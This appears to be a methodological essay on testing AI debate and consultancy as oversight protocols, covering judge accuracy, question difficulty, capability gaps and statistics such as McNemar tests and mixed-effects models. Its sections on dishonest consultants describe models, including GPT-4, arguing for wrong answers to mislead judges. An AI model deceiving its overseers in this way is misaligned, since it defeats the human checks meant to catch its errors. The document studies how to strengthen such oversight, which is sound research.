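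The pairings also don't separate the capability gap from task difficulty. Two of the three gains came from ARC-AGI-2, and both null results came from code. Elasky and colleagues note that ARC-AGI-2 is much harder than the programming problems, and that they can't cleanly distinguish the critic's lead from broader differences in capability. They also don't break down the results within a task by problem difficulty. An appendix refers to a difficulty stratification in the main text, but the main text splits the results by whether the proposed solution was correct.

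Their most useful evidence on the gap comes from a smaller experiment, in which a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, also read the finished code transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing, with the same problems, solutions and arguments. They also tried both judges with a simpler prompt, without the instructions to distrust the proposer and construct their own tests.

| Judge | Prompt | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain from debate |
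|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 (not significant) |

(Rounding explains the differences of 0.1.)

Scores under debate were nearly the same every time. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank because the stronger judge did better under consultancy, which left the critic fewer mistakes to correct. The narrower capability gap therefore reduced the benefit of debate, and a change in questions can't explain the reduction.

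However, rewording the judge's instructions cut the gain by almost half without changing either model's ability. The original prompt had made the smaller judge worse at consultancy, which made debate look better by comparison. A gap measured by how well the judge labels answers depends partly on the prompt, so the prompt needs to be the same in every condition and ideally tested in more than one version. The gpt-oss judge got worse with the simpler prompt, so no single wording is likely to suit every judge.

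### Human judges and weaker models

The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues included judges much further from the debater in capability, such as people without specialist knowledge. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before the debate and again after it.

The human experiments had 507 participants in five groups. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) in the group that read a debate on the question they had already answered, with no discussion afterwards. In the consultancy group, the change from 51.3% to 48.8% was not significant.

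The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate. The group's initial accuracy was well below the 50% expected from guessing, and below the average of about 48% for human judges across the study. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, so the low start could be partly chance. If some of them were guessing and guessed again, their accuracy would have drifted back towards 50% even if the debate hadn't helped. Two other groups also read debates before discussing the question. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points at the debate stage, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. Pooling the three groups, with sizes inferred from the published percentages, gives a rise of about ten points, from 48% to 59%.

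Results for model judges were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved in accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = 0.068). Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant change. The three small open models all became less accurate, and Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the judges a general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that they have never existed. The belief was true for half of the judgments and false for the other half. The overall averages for Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed, but the averages within each half did.

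| Belief given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92% → 75% |
| False | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11% → 21% |
| Average | 52.3% → 50.8% | 51.5% → 48.0% |

Debate slightly strengthened judges' existing beliefs, while consultancy moved judges away from theirs, whether those beliefs were true or false. This is probably because a judge in a debate always hears an argument for its own side, while a judge in consultancy may hear only the opposing one. From the averages alone, both protocols would appear to have almost no effect, but the difference between them matters for oversight because judges who start with false beliefs are the ones who need correcting.

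This split avoids regression to the mean because the researchers assigned the beliefs instead of sorting the judges by their answers. But the prompt asked judges both to adopt a perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some may have been weighing conflicting instructions as well as evidence. Results also differed for other models. Among judgments that began from a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

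Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that their results fit the idea that debate works best when the gap is neither too small nor too large. If so, Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debater to benefit, and the small open models too weak. Their task-specific measure doesn't support this very well. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 both scored about 85% before the debate, so they were about equally far from the debater on these questions, yet their accuracy moved in opposite directions. Human judges started near chance, which probably put them furthest from the debater, and they improved. But people and language models differ in many ways besides how many answers they know, and one of those differences may matter more than the gap. The researchers say they didn't vary the gap directly.

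### Crossing several judges with the same difficulty strata

Replacing a judge with a stronger one changes both the capability gap and which questions are hard, because a question the weaker judge could only guess at may be easy for the stronger one. If each judge's unaided accuracy determines its hard subset, comparing the two judges on "hard questions" means comparing them on different sets of questions.

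The next table shows how this can mislead. It has three strata of equal size, sorted by a difficulty measure that doesn't depend on either judge.

| Difficulty | Expert model alone | Weaker judge, alone → with debate | Stronger judge, alone → with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 90% → 90% | 95% → 95% |
| Medium | 95% | 55% → 75% | 90% → 90% |
| Hard | 60% | 50% → 50% | 55% → 55% |

Suppose a paper calls a question hard when a judge working alone scores below 60% on it. The weaker judge's hard subset then contains both the medium and hard strata, and debate raises accuracy there by ten points. The stronger judge's hard subset contains only the hard stratum, and debate adds nothing. Debate helps neither judge on the hardest third of the questions, and the weaker judge's whole gain comes from medium questions, which both the expert model and the stronger judge can answer. Yet the paper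 would report that debate helps more on hard questions when the capability gap is wide.

Testing every judge on the same strata, as in the table, is a *crossed design*. Within a row, both judges see the same questions, so a difference in the protocol effect comes from the judges. Differences within a column come from the questions, because the judge is the same. An experiment with only one judge can't separate the judge's influence from the questions', because the judge's gap to the expert model changes whenever the difficulty does. An experiment that gives each judge its own task can't separate them either, and the code and logic pairings came close to doing this.

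Some comparisons within a row can still mislead. On the medium questions, the stronger judge gained nothing because it had little room to improve, so the result isn't evidence that a narrow gap makes debate fail. The clearest comparisons come from strata where every judge does badly alone and the expert model does well. If no stratum meets both conditions, the experiment needs different questions or a stronger expert model.

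The difficulty scores should come from people or models that take no other part in the experiment. Experimenters need to report every judge's unaided accuracy at each difficulty level, because judges can disagree about which questions are hard. If a judge does better alone on the "hard" questions than on the "medium" ones, the levels don't describe difficulty for that judge. Testing whether debate works best at a moderate gap requires at least three judges, since two can't show a rise followed by a fall. A fuller version would also vary the expert model, because a stronger expert may affect the results differently from a weaker judge.

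This can be inexpensive with model judges. If the judge doesn't ask questions during the debate, experimenters can generate each transcript once and show it to every judge, as Elasky and colleagues did with their two Qwen judges. They estimate that the whole debate run for that pairing, with 976 problems and cached solutions, cost about $58, and having another judge read the finished transcripts should cost less. Human judges are harder to fit into the design because they remember questions, so each person would have to see a small selection from every stratum, and different people would have to judge the same questions under different protocols.

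A first version may not need new debates. Elasky and colleagues released their cached outputs, and the gpt-oss and Qwen pairings worked on the same set of programming problems. Someone could sort the problems by how many of the two gpt-oss models solved them, then compare the two Qwen judges within each group. With so few attempts per problem, the sorting would be rough and would blur any real differences between the groups. But because the difficulty labels would come from a different model family, chance failures in a Qwen judge's own run couldn't create a false effect.

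## What studies on deliberately hard questions have reported

Several research teams have tested debate only on questions they expected judges to find hard. This stops easy questions from inflating or diluting the average, but it doesn't show how the effect of debate changes with difficulty. Suppose debate adds 10 points on hard questions. If it adds 20 on easy ones, its benefit is shrinking with difficulty and may vanish on even harder questions. If it adds nothing on easy ones because judges already know the answers, its benefit has so far grown with difficulty. An experiment with only hard questions would show a 10-point gain in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers need to test the same judges and protocol on at least two levels of difficulty.

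Questions within a hard subset vary in difficulty. QuALITY-HARD includes questions that two of the five timed readers answered correctly and questions that none did. Michael et al. and Khan et al. also kept only questions that every untimed reader answered correctly. Their questions are hard for a judge without the story but easy for an expert who has read it, so these experiments can't show what debate does when the expert is unsure of the answer.

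### Judges who could skim the story

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* tested debate with one written argument for each answer and no replies. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for assigned answers in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations. Then 194 crowdworkers answered the questions with 90 seconds of access to the whole story. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments. They were most accurate with the quotations and no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone.

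The researchers kept a question if at least three of QuALITY's five timed readers had picked the same wrong option, or if more than half of the untimed readers had named the same wrong option as the most tempting. An appendix splits the workers' accuracy by which group of readers had singled out the wrong option, which comes close to a breakdown by difficulty.

| Who singled out the wrong option | Story alone | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
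|---|---|---|---|
| Timed readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Both groups | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Every question in the top two rows meets QuALITY's definition of hard, because most timed readers got it wrong. The bottom row can include easier questions, yet the workers did worst there. The researchers had expected the opposite and found no compelling explanation, but they suggest that having more time and only two options made it easier to search for the answer. The difficulty label, which was based on four options and a shorter time limit, ranked these groups in the wrong order for the workers.

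The quotations added about four points in the top row and ten in the bottom row, so they may have helped most where workers did worst with the story alone, but the evidence for this is weak. The released data contain 1,472 questions, with three workers per question in each condition. If each of these two rows holds a quarter of the questions, the six-point difference between the gains has a standard error of about three points, even if all judgments are treated as independent. A score that was low by chance with the story alone would also make the bottom row look harder and its gain look larger. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy by two to five points in every row, so there is no sign that they helped on any group of questions.

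Most of the same researchers then tested whether debate needs replies. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had writers rebut each original argument. The researchers chose the 16 most accurate judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. All judges had the story and the quotations, and the researchers compared their answers with and without the arguments.

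Judges could also abstain, which under the original bonuses paid off for a judge who was less than 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75%. Excluding abstentions, judges who had read the counter-arguments were right 78% of the time under the original bonuses, compared with 81% for judges without arguments. Under the stricter bonuses, both groups were right about 83% of the time. None of these differences was significant. Poor writing probably doesn't explain why the arguments failed to help, because raters gave them an average of more than 7 out of 10 and judged that at least 85% of the counter-arguments responded to the argument they were attacking.

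Excluding abstentions changes which questions are counted, since judges presumably abstain more on hard ones. Abstention rates were similar with and without arguments (22% and 20% under the stricter bonuses), so any distortion is probably small. But judges could still have abstained on different questions in the two conditions, and only a difficulty label assigned beforehand would show that.

While reading a sample of the arguments, Parrish and colleagues noticed two kinds of question. Some had a clearly correct answer, and the writer defending it could point to facts in the story. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the story's mood, and the arguments for the two answers were more evenly matched. They suspect that interpretive questions make reading comprehension an especially difficult test for debate, but they don't report accuracy for each kind. The existing results could still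 be split this way if raters who hadn't seen the arguments labeled all the questions.

The paper concludes that debate isn't a helpful format for reading comprehension. That conclusion would be too broad if arguments helped judges on factual questions but misled them on interpretive ones, since the average effect could then be close to zero.

### Judges who never saw the story

Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who can skim the story may pay little attention to the arguments. The survey in the single-turn study gives this some support. Of 91 workers, 21 said they ignored the arguments from the start or gave up on them, 51 said they used them, and the other answers were unclear. In the next two experiments, judges saw only the parts of the story that debaters or consultants quoted.

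| Experts | Judges | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured separately | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured separately | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The ten-point difference in the top row comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The percentages correspond to 24 wrong verdicts in debate and 25 in consultancy. The result is fragile, because one more correct verdict in consultancy would have raised the p-value to about 0.07.

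The two conditions also ran at different times. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, by which time some participants had changed. They attribute the delay to limits on engineering time, participants' availability and their own foresight. They fitted a model that adjusts for differences in skill between judges, but not for differences between questions, and the difference between conditions remained barely significant (p = 0.0487). The averages they report imply that the debates covered about 107 questions and the consultancies about 61, so one set could have been somewhat easier. Nothing suggests that the consultancies got the harder questions, but including a term for each question in the model would have addressed that possibility directly.

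The judges' scores, which penalize extra rounds as well as confident mistakes, averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. The consultancy average is below the −1 a judge would get by stopping immediately at 50/50, even though 74% of the consultancy verdicts were right. Consultancies also took more rounds than debates (4.0 against 2.7).

Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgments from 21 people on 47 questions. Debate beat consultancy both when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048). Asking questions made no difference to accuracy in debate.

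The 60% figure for unaided human judges apparently comes from a different set of questions. The researchers list it as a separate experiment with 24 questions and note that each human experiment used a new set. If accuracy varies between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 24 questions has a standard error of about five points. An error that size can't explain a 28-point gain over unaided accuracy, but it would matter if the gain were split by difficulty.

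For the model judge, debate recovered about 62% of the performance gap and consultancy about 13%, calculated from the figures in the table and the judge's 92.5% accuracy with the full story. The human result is less certain because the experiment had no human judges who read the story. If the ceiling is QuALITY's published 89% accuracy for untimed readers, debate recovered 97% of the gap. Khan and colleagues expect the true ceiling to be higher after their filtering, and a ceiling of 100% would lower the figure to 70%.

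### Honest and dishonest consultants

Both teams split their consultancy results by whether the consultant was defending the right answer. Experimenters assign the consultant's answer at random, so the split isn't confounded with question difficulty. In Michael and colleagues' study, dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, so judges were 60% accurate with them. If about half of the consultants were dishonest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies accuracy of about 88% with honest ones.

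The pattern reversed when GPT-4 was the consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. The researchers think that GPT-4 lied badly and that catching it in a lie gave judges a strong clue, while judges had no such clue when it was honest and kept doubting it. A protocol tested only with GPT-4 would have looked safe against dishonest experts in general.

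Splitting the dishonest consultancies further by difficulty would show whether judges resist lies only on the easier questions. Michael and colleagues have too few for this, with about 48 dishonest human consultants, fewer than 20 of whom succeeded. Khan and colleagues probably have more than 200 judgments of dishonest consultants, but these cover only 47 questions, and a judge's result on one question is weak evidence about the others.

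### What the mistakes have in common

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict. They found that three of those debates (13%) and one of those consultancies (4%) used a question with a false premise or a plainly wrong official answer. Dropping these four cases would raise accuracy to 86% in debate and 75% in consultancy, but would leave in any flawed questions that judges happened to get right.

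The debaters' ratings of the official answers allow a fairer correction because they cover every debate, whatever the verdict. Debaters called the answer completely ambiguous in 10% of cases and rated it more likely wrong than right in another 3%. Recomputing accuracy under both protocols without these questions could show that debate's advantage is larger or smaller than ten points.

Khan and colleagues did a similar analysis of 161 wrong verdicts. In 26% of the mistaken debates, the correct answer was hard to show with quotations, and in 14% the story only implied it. (A debate could have several problems at once.) Both problems are features of the question, but they are evidence that debate struggles with such questions only if they were less common in the debates that judges got right. Judges were wrong in 12% of all debates. If the correct answer was hard to show with quotations in 26%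 of all debates, the error rate on those debates was also 12%. If it was hard to show in only 10%, the error rate on those was about 31%, against 10% on the rest.

The missing split affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that the debaters' skill limits judge accuracy. Khan and colleagues base this on their finding that the honest debater used evidence poorly in 67% of the debates that were judged wrongly. Better debaters would fix many of those mistakes if the story contained a decisive quotation that the honest debater missed, but they would help less if the mistakes were concentrated on questions that no quotation can settle. Labelling all 47 questions by how easily a quotation can prove the answer, without looking at the verdicts, would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

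### Were a few questions responsible for most mistakes?

Michael and colleagues found no clear evidence that the choice of question strongly determined the outcome. If some questions were much harder than others, repeated debates on the same question should tend to end the same way, so judges' correctness should vary less within a question than across the whole set. The variance was 0.15 within questions and 0.13 overall for human debate, and 0.21 and 0.20 for human consultancy.

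This check could easily miss a large difference in difficulty. If judges were right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 73% on the other half, the overall variance would be about 0.13 and the variance within questions about 0.12. An average of about 1.5 debates per question is too few to tell those two values apart. The result suggests that the debates weren't a mixture of certain wins and certain losses, but it doesn't justify ignoring difficulty.

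Khan and colleagues have better data for this because they collected four to eight human judgments on each question under each protocol. When they combined the judgments on each question, weighting them by confidence, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Voting can't correct an answer that most judges get wrong, so this means debate misled the weighted majority on only one or two of the 47 questions.

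That is encouraging, since it suggests that adding a few judges can fix most of the mistakes. It also means that these "hard" questions include almost none that judges consistently get wrong even after hearing a debate, so the experiment provides very little evidence about questions that hard.

Judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. In judgments from finished debate transcripts, the 65% made with at least 75% confidence were 94% accurate, which implies that the rest were about 77% accurate. A developer could use confidence to decide which verdicts to review, but grouping verdicts this way isn't a breakdown by question difficulty, because the debate itself affects the judge's confidence.

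### Stronger debaters and stronger judges

Khan and colleagues varied the ability of both the debaters and the judges, but did not divide the questions into groups. They built 20 debaters from four language models, strengthening some with best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N arguments and a second model picks the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

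Michael and colleagues observed the same pattern. When skilled human debaters replaced GPT-4, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. The two changes differ by 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about eight, so their data alone don't establish the pattern.

Khan and colleagues had several models judge identical transcripts for the same 400 questions. More capable judges recovered a larger share of the performance gap in debate but a smaller share in consultancy. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became noticeably less accurate after two rounds of debate, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed high.

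This is a crossed design with only one difficulty level. QuALITY includes the timed readers' results for each question, so the researchers could have, without running new debates, separated the questions that none of the five readers got right from those that one or two did. These labels would be noisy, and they would reflect difficulty for hurried readers rather than for judges who never see the text. Even so, the comparison would help test the paper's claim that debate should work better as models improve. If persuasive debaters help only on the easier of these hard questions, average accuracy will rise with debater skill for a while and then level off.

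### Easy and hard questions in the same experiment

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports results for easy and hard questions separately. Its debater is a language model trained by debating copies of itself. The paper compares debate with three kinds of consultancy. In single consultancy, the judge hears one side. In ensembled consultancy, the judge gives a separate verdict on a consultant for each side, and the experimenters combine the verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' cases together, but the consultants don't respond to each other.

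| Protocol | Easy questions | Hard questions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% | 16.8 |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% | 20.2 |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% | 19.9 |
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% | 16.8 |

Debate beats single consultancy by nine points on both easy and hard questions. The paper says the possibility that debate works only on simpler questions would deserve more serious attention if all the gains had been on easy ones. The gain on hard questions is evidence against that possibility, at least in its extreme form. But debate removes 34% of the errors on easy questions and only 21% of those on hard ones, so hard questions make up a larger share of the errors under debate than under consultancy.

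Comparing debate with double consultancy is more informative, because the judge hears both sides in each, but only in debate can the experts answer each other. Debate leads by 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones. This is consistent with rebuttals mattering most on hard questions, but it could also be chance. With 500 questions in each group, the difference between the two leads would have a standard error of nearly four points, or somewhat less if both protocols used the same questions.

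"Hard" here appears to mean that the debater model could not answer the question itself, because the paper cautions that training had taught the model to defend a given answer, not to find the right one. If so, judges reached 66% on questions where the debater would have chosen the wrong answer. That would be a good result for debate, since a mistaken model's arguments would still have led judges to the right answer more often than not. These questions would also be more likely to have wrong answer keys, which would lower the measured accuracy of every protocol.

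All of these figures compare one form of help with another. A judge who scored 57% under single consultancy might have done just as well by guessing. Testing whether debate beats no help on hard questions would require the judge's unaided accuracy in each group.

### Judges who know what the model thinks

A debate judge doesn't know which answer the model would have given, but someone checking a chatbot's answer does, and usually expects that answer to be right. Recchia and colleagues designed their two experiments around checking a chatbot's answer, and told participants that the model was correct most of the time but not always. They worried about confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

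The researchers had predicted that people who talked to the model would be more accurate than the model alone, and recruited enough participants for an 85% chance of detecting even a small advantage. Instead, these people were less accurate than the model. In the second experiment, both groups became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, after researching online.

This makes confidence a less reliable sign of accuracy than it was for Khan and colleagues, whose judges were usually right when they were sure. The protocol may explain the difference, since a debate always includes a case against each answer, while a person doing research can choose to look only for supporting evidence. The questions or the people could also explain it. An experiment could separate these explanations by using the same questions and judges and varying only whether the judges knew the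 model's answer.

In the 2022 sandwiching trial, participants probably benefited from knowing some things the model didn't, and Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models improve. If they are right, the trial's gains should be largest on questions that people could often answer alone but the model couldn't, and close to zero on questions that only the model could answer.

Their first experiment could provide a rough test. Participants gave probabilities before and after talking to the model, so one could use some participants' starting probabilities to sort the questions by difficulty for the others. Most questions would probably be rated about equally hard, though, because unaided accuracy averaged only 55% with two options.

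The researchers call for tests on harder problems, and for tests of whether protocols withstand evaluators' biases and beat simply accepting the model's answer. The model was right on exactly 75% of the questions they used, and testing for difficulty would require a different set. If a model were right on 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and judges using a protocol were right on 85% and 65%, the judges would average 75%. They would get the same score by accepting every answer, even though the protocol had corrected some of the model's mistakes on the hard questions.

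## Testing whether a protocol's effect differs on hard questions

A paper that breaks its results down by difficulty may claim that the protocol helps on hard questions, that it helps less on hard questions than on easy ones, or that it does no harm on hard questions. Each claim needs its own test.

In a hypothetical experiment, a model judge answers 400 easy questions and 200 hard ones, once alone and once after a debate. The experimenters sorted the questions by difficulty using separate unaided runs, so regression to the mean can't distort the results.

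| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 320 (80%) | 110 (55%) |
| Right after debate | 348 (87%) | 122 (61%) |
| Wrong alone, right after debate | 48 | 42 |
| Right alone, wrong after debate | 20 | 30 |
| Effect of debate (points) | +7 | +6 |
| 95% confidence interval (points) | +3.0 to +11.0 | −2.3 to +14.3 |

(Intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in about 95% of experiments.)

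The experimenters can conclude that debate helps on hard questions only if the interval for its effect there lies entirely above zero, which it doesn't here. To conclude that debate helps less on hard questions than on easy ones, they need an interval for the difference between the two effects (hard minus easy) that lies entirely below zero. The estimated difference is −1 point, with an interval from −10.2 to +8.2, so debate could help much less on hard questions than on easy ones, or somewhat more.

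Showing that a protocol does no harm requires a *non-inferiority test*, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one. No experiment can rule out a tiny loss, so the experimenters first state the largest loss they would tolerate, called the margin. They can claim non-inferiority if the interval contains no loss as large as the margin. In the example, debate passes with a margin of five points but fails with a margin of two.

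A five-point margin is too generous here because the judge scores 55% alone on two-option questions, so a five-point loss would reduce it to guessing. A judge that ignores the debate will also tend to pass the test, because the debate can't lower its accuracy. Experimenters who claim non-inferiority should therefore show that the judge used the transcript, for instance by reporting how many of its answers changed.

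In the two pairings where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from debate, it changed the judge's macro-F1 by +1.4 points with the gpt-oss models (interval −0.9 to +3.7) and by −0.2 points with the smaller Qwen models (−3.4 to +3.1). Whether debate passes depends on the margin. With a two-point margin, it would pass only in the gpt-oss pairing, where the interval rules out a loss that large. Both intervals are for all the problems together, so they don't rule out a larger loss on the hardest ones.

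### Significant on easy questions, not significant on hard ones

Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05). In the invented data, the gains from debate on easy and hard questions differ by only one point, but the gain is significant on easy questions (p = 0.0007) and not on hard ones (p = 0.16). The estimate for hard questions is noisier because there are half as many of them and the judge changed a larger share of its answers. A paper might mistake this difference in significance for evidence that debate helps only on easy questions.

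Gelman and Stern pointed out in 2006 that the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may not itself be significant. This can happen even when the two p-values are far apart. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p = 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, with p = 0.005, which many would consider strong evidence. These correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they come from two experiments of the same size, the difference between them is only about 1.1 times its standard error. Chance would produce a difference at least that large more than a quarter of the time if the true effects were equal.

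*Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) examined how often researchers conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other isn't. In 157 of the 513 articles reviewed, the researchers had to compare two effects. They tested the difference correctly in 78 articles and made this mistake at least once in the other 79. In about a third of those 79, the correct test would clearly have supported the claim anyway. In the rest, the non-significant effect was in the same direction as the significant one, and readers couldn't tell whether the two differed.

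Comparisons between protocols can go wrong in the same way. Carro and colleagues head one of their findings "Debate improves accuracy, whereas consultancy does not", based on separate before-and-after tests of their human judges (p = 0.028 for debate and p = 1.0 for consultancy). The published percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, with a standard error of about 7.6 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. The changes in accuracy differ by about 19 points, but more than half of that comes from the debate group's lower starting point. Testing the 19-point difference directly would also require knowing how many people in each group changed their answers.

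Two effects can both be significant and still differ in size. When Elasky and colleagues replaced their Qwen judge with a stronger one, debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points (interval 10.5 to 17.8) to 3.3 (0.8 to 5.8). Both gains are significant, but the difference between them is almost 11 points, with a standard error of roughly two.

### Tests for the same questions under two conditions

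*McNemar's test* uses only the questions on which the judge's result changed. If debate has no effect, a changed result is equally likely to be a correction or a new mistake, like a coin toss. With b corrections and c new mistakes,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

In the example, z is 12/√72, or about 1.4, on the hard questions and 28/√68, or about 3.4, on the easy ones. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. When there are only a few changes, calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly is safer than using this formula.

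McNemar's test covers one stratum at a time. To compare two strata, the experimenters calculate the effect in each, (b − c)/n, and its standard error:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives standard errors of 4.2 points for the hard questions and 2.0 for the easy ones. Because the strata contain different questions, the standard error of the difference is √(4.2² + 2.0²), or about 4.7 points. The observed difference of one point is far from significant (p = 0.83).

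A *paired bootstrap* produces the same kind of interval without a formula for the standard error:

1. Draw 400 easy and 200 hard questions at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and keep both of the judge's results for each question drawn.
2. Calculate the effect in each stratum and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

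Elasky and colleagues used a paired bootstrap for macro-F1, which has no simple standard error. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers bootstrapping unnecessary for an ordinary average over many questions.

A *permutation test* shuffles labels and checks how often the shuffled data produce a difference at least as large as the real one. Swapping "alone" and "after debate" within randomly chosen questions tests whether debate has any effect. To test whether the effect differs between strata, experimenters should score each question +1 for a correction, −1 for a new mistake and 0 for no change, then shuffle the "easy" and "hard" labels. The judge changes its answer less often on easy questions, so the scores can differ in spread even when the average effect is the same, which can distort the test. Dividing both the real and the shuffled differences by their standard errors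 reduces this problem.

The test also has to measure the difference being claimed. Elasky and colleagues tested whether the critic's opening statement changed the judge's agreement with correct and incorrect solutions by different amounts. In the Gemini pairing, agreement rose by 12.3 points for correct solutions and fell by 20.5 for incorrect ones, a significant difference (p = 0.002). This shows that the critic helped the judge tell the two apart, but not that it improved accuracy more on incorrect solutions, because agreeing less with incorrect solutions also raises accuracy. Accuracy rose by 12.3 points on correct solutions and 20.5 on incorrect ones, and the published p-value implies that this eight-point difference could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.4).

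### Why repeated judgments are not independent

Experimenters can learn more about the questions in an experiment by asking a model judge each one many times or by showing each one to several people. But the extra judgments add little information about other hard questions, which the conclusion is meant to cover.

Suppose a judge answers 100 questions ten times each, and its chance of being right varies evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. If an analyst treats the 1,000 answers as independent, the standard error of the judge's accuracy is about 1.6 points. The formulas in Miller's paper give about 3.2 points, because there are still only 100 questions. The simplest fix is to average the answers to each question and treat those averages as the data.

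Clark warned psychologists about a version of this mistake in 1973. Researchers were testing a few dozen words on many people and then drawing conclusions about words in general, without accounting for how other words might give different results. Judd, Westfall and Kenny showed in 2012 that social psychologists were making the same mistake with photographs and other test materials. They recommended statistical models that treat both the people and the materials as samples from larger groups.

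Results on different questions can also be related, since a judge who misunderstands a story may get several questions about it wrong. Miller handles this with *clustered standard errors*, which allow results within a group of related questions to be correlated. Clustering made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. For a protocol effect, the adjustment has to use the differences between conditions, because a story that makes a judge worse both alone and after debate may have no influence on the effect. A bootstrap can account for the same grouping by drawing whole stories instead of single questions.

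The same issue casts doubt on GPT-5.2's gain from debate (p = 0.044), the only significant one that Carro and colleagues found for a model judge without an assigned belief. The published percentages fit 198 judgments, but the experiment had only 100 subtopics, and the judge read each subtopic's debate twice, with the order of the arguments swapped. The researchers allowed for related judgments when they tested panels of judges, but apparently not for single judges. If the judge usually changed its answer in both orders or in neither, the experiment had closer to 99 independent results than 198, and the gain would no longer be significant.

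### One model for protocol, difficulty and capability gap

Dividing results by difficulty and by capability gap at the same time soon leaves few judgments in each group. A mixed-effects logistic regression uses all the judgments together. It predicts the log-odds of a correct verdict, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

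log-odds = β₀ + β₁T + β₂D + β₃G + β₄TD + β₅TG + β₆DG + β₇TDG + question terms + judge terms

T is 1 under the protocol and 0 under the comparison condition. D is the question's difficulty and G is the capability gap for that judge, each measured in separate attempts and rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Coefficient | What it measures |
|---|---|
| β₀ | Log-odds of a correct verdict without the protocol, at average difficulty and average gap |
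| β₁ | Effect of the protocol at average difficulty and average gap |
| β₂ | How the judge's results without the protocol change as questions get harder |
| β₃ | How they change as the gap widens |
| β₄ | How the protocol's effect changes as questions get harder |
| β₅ | How the protocol's effect changes as the gap widens |
| β₆ | Whether difficulty hurts judges more when the gap is wide, without the protocol |
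| β₇ | Whether the decline or growth of the protocol's effect with difficulty depends on the gap |

β₄ is the coefficient to check for the claim that a protocol helps less on hard questions, and β₇ is the one for the claim that it fails on them mainly when the judge is far weaker than the expert model. Suppose the answers are free-form, β₀ is 0.85, β₁ is 0.5, β₂ is −0.8 and β₄ is −0.3. With an average gap, the protocol raises accuracy from about 70% to 79% on a question of average difficulty. On a question one standard deviation harder, the log-odds are 0.05 without the protocol and 0.25 with it, so accuracy rises from about 51% to 56%.

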